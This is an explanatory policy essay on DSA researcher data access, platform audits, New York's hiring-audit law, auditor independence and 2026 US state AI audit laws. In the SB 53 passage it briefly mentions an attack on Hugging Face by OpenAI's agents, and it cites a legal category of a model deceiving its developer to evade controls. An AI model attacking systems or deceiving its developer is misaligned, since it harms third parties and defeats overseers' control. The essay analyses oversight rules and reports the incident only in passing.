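Researchers who are granted access may still receive little data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of the research tools that Meta and TikTok offer under Article 40(12) of the DSA. The auditors ran test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, saved everything that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent to the device, and then requested the same posts through the official tools.

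On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts were missing because the accounts that published them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political content. Some of the unavailable posts had already reached millions of views. TikTok's tool also returned only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok sends to a user's browser with each post. The missing information mostly records the platform's own decisions, such as moderation labels and demotions.

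If a platform removes the most harmful posts after a week and its research tool then omits them, a researcher will measure a less harmful feed than the one people saw. This bias is worse than a small sample. The auditors could detect the gap only because they had scraped the feeds themselves. That is a good reason to keep a right to scrape even where an official tool exists.

X's plan to correct its breaches deals mostly with how researchers get access. It promised free access, faster decisions, "appropriate volumes" of data and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, judged the plan insufficient in June 2026, chiefly because of how X proposed to audit it. The European Commission accepted it in July after clarifying several points, according to its *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with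 Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out, and an outside audit will follow. Bekavac and Palmieri want that audit to compare what the tool returns with what users see. Confirming only that X has an application form would not show whether the two match.

### What the designation of ChatGPT opens up

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The extra duties that come with designation apply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Researchers will then be able to use both parts of Article 40 on a chatbot for the first time.

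Article 40(12) may be of little use for studying ChatGPT, because its conversations are private unless users share them, whereas a social network has billions of public posts. Outsiders can already send the chatbot their own questions, within OpenAI's terms, and see how it answers, but they can't see what other users ask, how often conversations turn to self-harm, or what happens over weeks of use.

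They would need Article 40(4) for that. A team might ask, for instance, how often ChatGPT's safeguards activate when a user in the EU mentions suicide, broken down by age group, and whether a given update changed the rate. OpenAI could answer with totals, without revealing any conversations. A team that needed the conversations themselves would face the strictest version of the security conditions that Goanta and Iamnitchi failed to meet, and that strictness would be justified. Scope may also be disputed. Weller found it odd to treat ChatGPT as a search engine at all, and attributed that classification to the act's lack of a category for AI services. OpenAI could argue that a long personal conversation is not a search.

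### Publishing for everyone

When data is public, anyone can study it, so the law doesn't have to define who counts as a researcher. The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. The archive must include each advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main criteria used to target it and how many people it reached. Each entry must stay up for a year after the advertisement last appears. A journalist can use such an archive to find a scam that uses a politician's face, or to see which voters a party targeted.

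Companies have fought the archives in court with little success. Amazon won a temporary delay, but the Court of Justice overturned it, and Peers reports that the applications from pornography sites failed. Poor design has been a more effective form of resistance. The Commission found that X's archive was not properly searchable or reliable and that researchers could not query it with software. X has promised better search, faster responses and a programming interface.

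Even an archive that gives an ad's total reach and the targeting its buyer chose doesn't show how the platform's software picked viewers within that target. Ali and colleagues had to buy their own ads to find that Facebook showed lumber jobs mostly to men. Such an archive also omits ordinary posts, including political messages from influencers who hide that they were paid, which Goanta and Iamnitchi wanted to investigate.

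Platforms must also publish their yearly risk assessments, along with the reports of the auditors they hire. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the latest batch, and the authors' outlet has put the reports into a library that an AI assistant can search. Some reports contain useful admissions. Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but didn't make clear whether that was all the AI-generated videos on the platform or a small part of them. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem with images made elsewhere, while the Commission was investigating X's own chatbot, Grok, over such images.

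That last example fits a pattern Bekavac and Palmieri see in these reports, where platforms blame users' behaviour far more readily than their own design. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't establish whether companies keep people safe. The reports are more useful as a record of what a company knew and when. A platform that has listed a risk will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

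Incident reporting is meant to bring out what companies would not volunteer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computing-intensive AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises only four kinds:

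- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

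Neither a hiring filter that rejects every older applicant in the state nor a feed that deprives millions of people of sleep would qualify. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is harder to classify. If nobody was injured, it would most plausibly fall under the fourth heading, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and what the test was meant to provoke. The public would learn little from a report in any case, because SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests and provides only for anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

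For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's AI Act requires reports of a wider range of incidents. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count. These reports also go to officials. Both laws still rely on reports of separate events, and harm that builds up gradually has no single date on which to report it.

### Privacy, security and gaming

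The argument that openness helps people cheat is strong for ranking code, which spammers can exploit, but weak for advertisement archives, because knowing who paid for an advertisement doesn't help anyone get a harmful one past a platform's checks. Security is a serious reason to withhold some data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms object on that ground, but they must offer an alternative, and a regulator decides.

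Platforms' main argument against opening their data to researchers is privacy, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal shows that the risk is real. An academic's app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. Vetting researchers and using secure environments are sensible responses to that risk, but privacy doesn't justify withholding posts that anyone can read, particularly when the company sells them. X denied researchers access that it offered to any customer who paid $5,000 a month.

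Public data can still harm people when it is collected in bulk. Someone who deletes a post about an illness can fairly expect it to be removed from research tools too. The case for removal is much weaker for a video that the platform itself took down after two million people had watched it, and a rule could treat the two differently.

Strict privacy rules also make the research they allow harder to verify. Researchers who receive data under Article 40(4) may not show it to academics outside their application, including the reviewers of their paper. If a team finds that TikTok's feed favoured a candidate, TikTok can check the numbers against its own records, but an outside expert who doubts them would have to file a new application and wait for the Irish regulator.

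## What legally required audits have produced

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, pay for the audit and publish the report. The auditor is entitled to access internal data, documents, staff, premises and algorithmic systems, which most researchers cannot do. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring audits of hiring software. Both laws have been in force long enough to be judged by their results.

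### How an Article 37 audit works

The audit covers every duty that the act's main chapter places on a platform, from offering users a point of contact to assessing systemic risks, along with any DSA code of conduct the company has signed. At Booking.com this came to 80 duties. The Commission's audit rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require the auditor to give a verdict on each duty of positive, positive with comments, or negative. The overall opinion is negative if any verdict is negative, and qualified if none is negative but at least one is positive with comments.

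Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, which the rules define as a high but not absolute level. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that this requires an auditor to affirm that the platform complies. Under the lower standard of limited assurance, an auditor would only have to report finding no sign of a breach. Auditors choose their own samples, and the platform may not interfere. If the audit opinion is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to respond. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

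In the first round, all the auditors except those of X and Wikipedia worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of things other than financial accounts. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list its five ways of gathering evidence. For the duty to confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content, they might look like this:

- **Inspection:** the auditor reads the policy, or the code that sends the confirmation.
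- **Observation:** the auditor watches an employee handle a report.
- **Inquiry:** the auditor asks a manager how the process works.
- **Confirmation:** the auditor asks people who reported something whether they got a reply.
- **Re-performance:** the auditor carries out the procedure independently, for instance by sending in a report.

All five cover a single point in time. That suits accounting controls, which rarely change unless someone decides to change them, but a recommender system keeps learning from its users after the audit ends.

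### Three rounds of reports

The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*). Eighteen services received adverse or qualified opinions (Compact, *From regulation to reality*). The exception was Wikipedia, which passed on all 77 duties that applied to it.

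Some audits found specific problems with the figures companies had published. Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to the company's internal data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's transparency report. Deloitte also found that Booking.com had published inaccurate totals for government orders about illegal products. LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems behind its transparency figures, so Deloitte could not verify the figures. Outsiders could not have discovered these problems, which matter to anyone who uses the published figures as evidence.

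The second round of audits, in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the verdicts on individual duties. KPMG audits platforms under the act, so it is partly reviewing its own industry's work.

| Verdicts on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
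| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, because one negative verdict is enough to fail a service. If a service had 80 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of passing them all would be 0.94⁸⁰, or about 0.7%. In practice, failures cluster in particular companies, so a few services do pass them all, but the overall opinion is still a poor measure of how well a platform behaves.

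The improvement in the individual verdicts also needs cautious interpretation, because the percentages in each column add up to 100% and so evidently exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion for 18% of services on the central duty to identify and assess systemic risks. They gave 32% a positive verdict, 45% a positive verdict with comments and 5% a negative one.

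Auditors were strictest on duties whose performance can be counted or timed. For example, 43% of services failed the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about their reports of illegal content and how to appeal, up from 15% a year earlier. Negative verdicts on recommender systems fell to zero, but the duties involved are to explain the main factors behind recommendations and to offer a feed that does not use profiling. A platform can do both while its feed still causes users to lose sleep. Two months after these reports, the Commission issued its preliminary finding against TikTok's design. However, one auditor failed a service over infinite scroll and time-limited offers under the act's ban on manipulative design, so the audits can cover such features.

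Other results are hard to interpret. X's auditor gave no negative verdict on any duty but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram were in much the same position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from a perfect record to the highest share of negative verdicts without changing its auditor. Part of that change may come from how KPMG counted verdicts, since Wikipedia's auditor gave one verdict per article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty in the article.

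Companies had not published all the third-round reports by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. A clear benchmark seems to make it easier for an auditor to contradict a client, though Pornhub has not changed its policy. This round was also due to cover the EU's code of conduct on disinformation for the first time (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated in August, will have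 to arrange their own audits.

### Five weaknesses

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first-round reports and concluded that five weaknesses severely limited their usefulness.

Auditors gave no conclusion on platforms' compliance with duties that the Commission was investigating. At Facebook, EY left out 14 provisions, including those on assessing systemic risk, protecting minors and giving researchers access to public data. KPMG left out six at TikTok. EY argued that the Commission might hold evidence that EY had not seen, and a trade group of audit firms, the European Contact Group, had recommended leaving out duties under investigation. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits such gaps, and EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Investigations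 can last for years, so the duties that there is most reason to suspect a platform has breached can go unaudited for that long.

Auditors also let companies define their own duties. The act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook interpreted "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours in the region concerned. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The act also requires Facebook to offer a feed without profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version of this option does not stay on after a user selects it, but EY did not raise the problem. The reports did make the companies' definitions public, so others can now challenge them.

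Testing was thin, as far as anyone can tell from the reports. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content, EY wrote that it had inspected "a submission". The number of cases matters a great deal. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 300 tested cases succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1%. With 25 cases the limit is 11%, and with one it is 95%, so a single successful submission shows only that the system can work.

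Auditors checked how platforms had assessed their risks but seldom whether the assessments were right. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had ever questioned them. Albert reports that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but did not say whether any particular feature had needed one. An auditor working this way could pass a platform that rated lost sleep as a minor risk, as long as the platform documented its scoring clearly.

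Finally, the auditors declined to judge the algorithms. EY wrote that it was giving no opinion or assurance about how YouTube designs, runs and monitors its algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements elsewhere. EY checked documentation and code to see whether the main parameters matched YouTube's public description of them. It said it went no further because algorithms may be biased or may not work as intended, which Holznagel considers a reason to examine them. The audit rules require tests of algorithms only where an auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel asks how an auditor could have no such doubts after years of research, journalism and leaks about recommender systems.

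### FTI Consulting's audit of X

Auditors could choose whether to judge duties that the Commission was already investigating. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, judged X's systemic-risk duties even though the Commission had been investigating X's handling of systemic risk since December 2023. It was the only auditor in that round to give negative verdicts on those duties.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but could not produce the document. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their spread. FTI objected that X counted this policy only as a safeguard, although leaving such posts up may also create risk. FTI ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms of service were in plain language, and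 disclosed its benchmark.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO for the next round. The act does not forbid changing auditors, and regular rotation can protect independence. But FTI's verdict had been critical, and BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

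Albert points out that the criticisms of X in FTI's audit were also mostly procedural. After reviewing X's internal processes, FTI concluded that the company met its duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission later fined X for breaching that duty. A few test applications for access, or a count of past rejections, might have revealed the problem.

### The same duties, checked differently

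Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had checked three duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
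| Show no profiling-based ads to known minors | Said it had validated the sorting of users by age, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age users state; Meta shows known minors no ads | Gave no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, leaving age detection unexamined |
| Allow no ad targeting by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted who was responsible for the data by contract | Tested that the system blocked banned keywords |

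None of the checks on sensitive data would detect an algorithm that infers illness from viewing habits and targets ads accordingly. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were also nearly identical, although the two services differ in their users and in how people use them.

KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence about TikTok's feed options and gave a worse verdict than EY, which assessed YouTube positively and made confident statements without publishing supporting figures. A platform's result may therefore depend on how candid its auditor is. Tallies of the verdicts also conflict, with Solarova and colleagues reporting negative conclusions for TikTok and Zornetta's table listing none.

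They propose adding behavioural tests with automated accounts. In their example, an auditor creates two sets of accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, such as gaming or fitness. The accounts build up a viewing history and then use the platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditor counts how many ads match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts do not see significantly fewer matching ads than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

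That last step is a mistake, because a small test will often miss a real difference. Suppose a platform profiles only adults, and 30% of their ads match their interests, while 24% of minors' ads match by coincidence. With 200 ads in each group, the auditor would miss the gap nearly three times out of four and so wrongly accuse the platform. A better test would compare minors with one another, checking whether the gaming accounts see more gaming ads than the fitness accounts do. Even then, an ad chosen to match the video beside it could look like profiling.

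Solarova and colleagues concede that tests using scripted accounts are difficult to build, that these accounts behave unlike real users, and that other researchers have found many published results hard to replicate. Test accounts also can't check a company's complaint handling or governance, so they would supplement the existing audits. The proposal is still sound, because it would at least produce evidence about what the feeds do.

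### The auditors' case

The audit firms had reason to be cautious. The Commission adopted the detailed audit rules in October 2023, when the first audit period had already begun. Many platforms had never had such controls audited, and the act leaves terms such as "easy to access" undefined. Financial auditors, by contrast, can rely on standards that took decades to develop.

Large audit firms had also warned the Commission during its consultation that leaving auditors to devise their own criteria would make reports hard to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. Zornetta notes that there are few precedents for giving reasonable assurance about systems like these, even in environmental reporting. If EY had defined "frequently" itself, it would have decided a question that belongs to the Commission and the courts.

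The audits have also had effects inside companies. An article by Compact describes platforms hiring compliance officers, building up risk management teams and sometimes delaying new features. It presents this as the experience of people who work with most of the platforms, so they are well informed but not neutral.

These arguments are a better excuse for vague verdicts than for missing tests. An auditor can report how often Facebook suspends repeat offenders without an official definition of "frequently". Holznagel also accepts that auditors would disagree about the law, as lower courts do, and thinks their disagreement would help settle what the law means. The firms' best defence is that this was the first year, which becomes a weaker excuse with each round of audits.

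### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144 requires a much narrower audit than the DSA. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in New York City unless they have had it audited for bias and notified candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit doesn't cover age, so it would not have tested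 for iTutorGroup's age limits.

A ratio based on the median score can miss a large gap among the people an employer selects. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, made up of 140 men and 60 women, the ratio for those selected is 0.43. Employers can also leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, and the rules let auditors decide how to examine the tool and interpret the evidence. The audit firm Eticas, which collected audits while building software to automate them, lists data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

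Few employers have published audit results. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to candidates.

### Why an employer's silence is uninformative

More than 370 of those employers may have been breaking the law, but nobody outside them can know. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's definition, as given in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, the most important factor, or one used to override conclusions based on other factors. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. If recruiters see a score but the employer says they give more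 weight to experience, no audit is required.

An employer that publishes nothing may therefore use no such software, or use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It may also have been too lenient in judging itself exempt, or be ignoring the law. Job applicants can't tell which of these is true, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The same discretion skews which audit results are published. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to reconsider whether the law applies to it, since rejected applicants could use the audit against it in court. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold, but selective publication could produce that pattern. In a hypothetical group of 100 employers with covered tools, half have ratios below 0.8. If 30 employers with good results publish them and only three with bad results do, 91%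 of the published audits will show good results.

New York City has done little to find violations of Local Law 144. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published a review that called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). DCWP handled complaints poorly and rarely looked for violations on its own initiative. It has agreed to most of the recommended changes (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Better inspections would help, but they can't rely on complaints, because applicants often don't know that software screened them.

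The DSA avoids this problem because the Commission publishes a list of the companies that must have an audit. Anyone could therefore see that Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no report by December 2025. Unlike the DSA, New York's law specifies a calculation that every auditor must perform. A law that combined the two approaches would specify in advance both which companies must have an audit and what the auditor must calculate.

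### How to recognise an empty audit

A reader with a published audit and an hour to spare can look for a few warning signs:

- **The criteria repeat the law.** If the report quotes a duty and then adopts the company's definition of it, the auditor has checked only whether the company follows its own rules.
- **There are verbs but no numbers.** "Inspected" and "ascertained" mean little unless the auditor says how many cases it examined, how it chose them and how many failed.
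- **The gaps fall on the important duties.** It is worth reading the withheld conclusions before the positive ones, along with any passage on "inherent limitations".
- **All the evidence came from the company.** A stronger audit includes something the auditor produced, such as a recalculated figure or the results from test accounts.
- **The measurement doesn't match the use.** A hiring audit based on the median reveals little about an employer that interviews only the top tenth.
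- **Nothing happened afterwards.** The company's response should show what it changed. If it rejected the findings and then hired a different auditor, the two reports are worth reading side by side.

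## Making auditors independent and answerable

Under the DSA, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so a strict auditor risks losing a client, while a lenient one risks little unless somebody checks its work. After FTI Consulting criticised X's handling of systemic risk, X hired BDO for the next audit. X may have had other reasons for the change, but every audit firm could see that X did not rehire FTI after a critical report. The same problem affects advanced AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have selected.

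An auditor can favour a client without lying. It can accept the client's definition of a duty, or test one case instead of 300.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a remedy for this conflict on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

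- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due only to more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest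 plants cut theirs the most.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without re-checks, or the reverse. There is reason to think they work best in combination. Let R be the future income an auditor expects to lose by reporting honestly, q the chance that a re-check exposes a false report, and L the penalty for one. A false report pays if

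R > q × L

Suppose an honest negative opinion raises the chance of losing a client by 30 percentage points, and the client is worth $2 million in future profits. R, the auditor's expected loss from reporting honestly, is then $600,000. If re-checks expose one false report in ten, the penalty must exceed $6 million to deter the auditor. Random assignment brings R close to zero because the client no longer chooses the auditor. A much smaller penalty can then deter false reports.

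### From smokestacks to algorithms

New York's hiring audits resemble the Gujarat audits most closely. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by a fixed method, so a second auditor with the same data should get the same number. The city could collect a fee from employers, assign auditors at random and recalculate a sample of the ratios. That would deal with lenient auditors, but not with employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them, whereas the plants in the Gujarat study were already subject to audit.

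This model is harder to apply to the DSA's audits. A second measurement can show that a smoke reading was false, but it cannot show that EY was wrong to accept Facebook's view that "frequently" means seven violations in a year. Re-checks could still catch poor testing, for example by sending a platform 300 reports of illegal content and counting the confirmations. They would have to follow quickly, because a recommender system may change within a month.

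The market is also far smaller. The second round of DSA audits covered 23 services, and three accounting firms carried out nearly all the audits in the first round. A random draw among three firms might assign a platform to one that already advises it on something else. Even fewer companies develop the most advanced models, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors for them. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the companies.

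Honest audit reports reduced pollution in a state whose regulator could punish polluters, but an honest report on an algorithm is less likely to change anything if no law forbids what the auditor found.

### Selection, pay and competing loyalties

The Gujarat trial changed both who selected the auditor and who paid. Changing only one leaves the auditor partly dependent on the company. If a company pays into a central pool but still chooses its auditor, lenient firms will get more work. If a regulator chooses the auditor but the company negotiates the fee, the company can keep the fee too low for thorough testing. Audit laws commonly ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient because it wants next year's contract.

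Rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. The DSA allows up to ten consecutive years, which is long enough for a comfortable relationship to form. But frequent rotation at the company's discretion makes it easier to drop a critical auditor. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with no renewal and no dismissal without the regulator's consent, would address both problems. However, each new auditor would have to learn a complicated system, and there may be too few qualified firms to rotate among.

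Consulting work also makes auditors dependent on the companies they audit. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the new state audit laws, uses the same case in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* to argue that reputation keeps auditors honest, since Andersen collapsed after the scandal. But Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had that reputation to lose.

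The DSA bars auditors from selling a platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. Auditors may still sell unrelated services, so a firm could audit a platform's recommender system while hoping to win the platform's tax work.

### Competence, publication and reporting to the regulator

An independent auditor may still be unskilled. Certificates and years of experience are indirect evidence of skill. A regulator could test skill directly by giving candidates a system with planted faults and counting how many they find. Medical laboratories already take similar tests, in which an outside body sends them samples and compares their results with the expected ones. The planted faults would have to change regularly so that candidates could not prepare by learning the faults used in earlier tests.

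Publishing audit reports lets outsiders spot weak audits, as Holznagel did with the first DSA audits. They may spot less if a company redacts its own report, because it has reason to treat embarrassing details as trade secrets. Alternatively, the regulator could receive the complete report and rule on disputed redactions.

Auditors could also have a duty to alert the regulator themselves, as they do under US securities law. When an auditor formally reports uncorrected illegal acts to a company's board, the company has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must. Such a duty could make employees more guarded with auditors, but without one, a confidentiality agreement may prevent an auditor who finds something dangerous from telling anyone except the client.

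### Liability for a negligent opinion

An audited company can usually sue its auditor for careless work under their contract, but the people its AI system harms have no contract with the auditor, and courts have long hesitated to let outsiders sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accountants' certification of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay for mere negligence, because that could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many states have since relaxed the rule, usually for people the auditor knew would rely on the report.

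Physical injury can lead to a different result. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must act if evidence suggests the products may not comply with the rules. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim in that case, while a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

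Diffuse harm makes the court's worry in *Ultramares* more serious. In the earlier example, lost sleep cost users €135 million in total. An auditor who charged €1 million and faced the whole bill might refuse the work or fill its report with disclaimers, as EY did for YouTube's algorithms. Capping liability at ten times the fee would still put €10 million at stake. Claimants would also have to show what a careful auditor would have done, which is difficult while the methods remain unsettled. For now, re-checks backed by fines or the loss of a licence would probably discipline auditors better than lawsuits from users, because they don't require anyone to prove that a bad audit caused a particular loss.

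### The state laws of 2026

Three American states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors, and Virginia ordered a study. The table draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
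|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 | State sets criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors | State opens a register by 2029; unregistered auditors may not sell covered audits |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", under security rules set by the developer | No right of access | No right of access in the digest |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; no pay tied to results | State must consider conflicts of interest, outside control and pay tied to results | No interests likely to impair independence; no job-seeking with the client during the audit |
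| Publication | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | Auditor reports its methods and funding to the state, not its findings | Auditor gives its report to the client |
| Sanctions | Fines for the developer | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

**Illinois** is the first state to require audits of advanced AI developers. Its law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The audit covers compliance with only one section of the act, though *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Latham & Watkins; Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the whole act. The audited section requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and avoid misleading statements about risk. The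 duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could give a clean report without checking them.

The developer writes its own safety framework, which must cover a list of required topics, so the auditor mostly checks whether the company follows its own rules, as with Facebook's definition of "frequently". The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. The act grants access to "materials" but does not mention staff interviews or tests of the model, so auditors may have to argue that these are included.

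The developer also decides what to redact before publication, though it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. State officials receive only the redacted report. Another section exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, although the act gives them no clear right to obtain one. The act doesn't require auditors to alert the state to danger, and it has no rotation rule, cooling-off period or express ban on consulting. A large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but the act doesn't define the term.

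The act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, those caps are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue, compared with up to 6% under the DSA. Only the attorney general can sue. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit or violating its own framework, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

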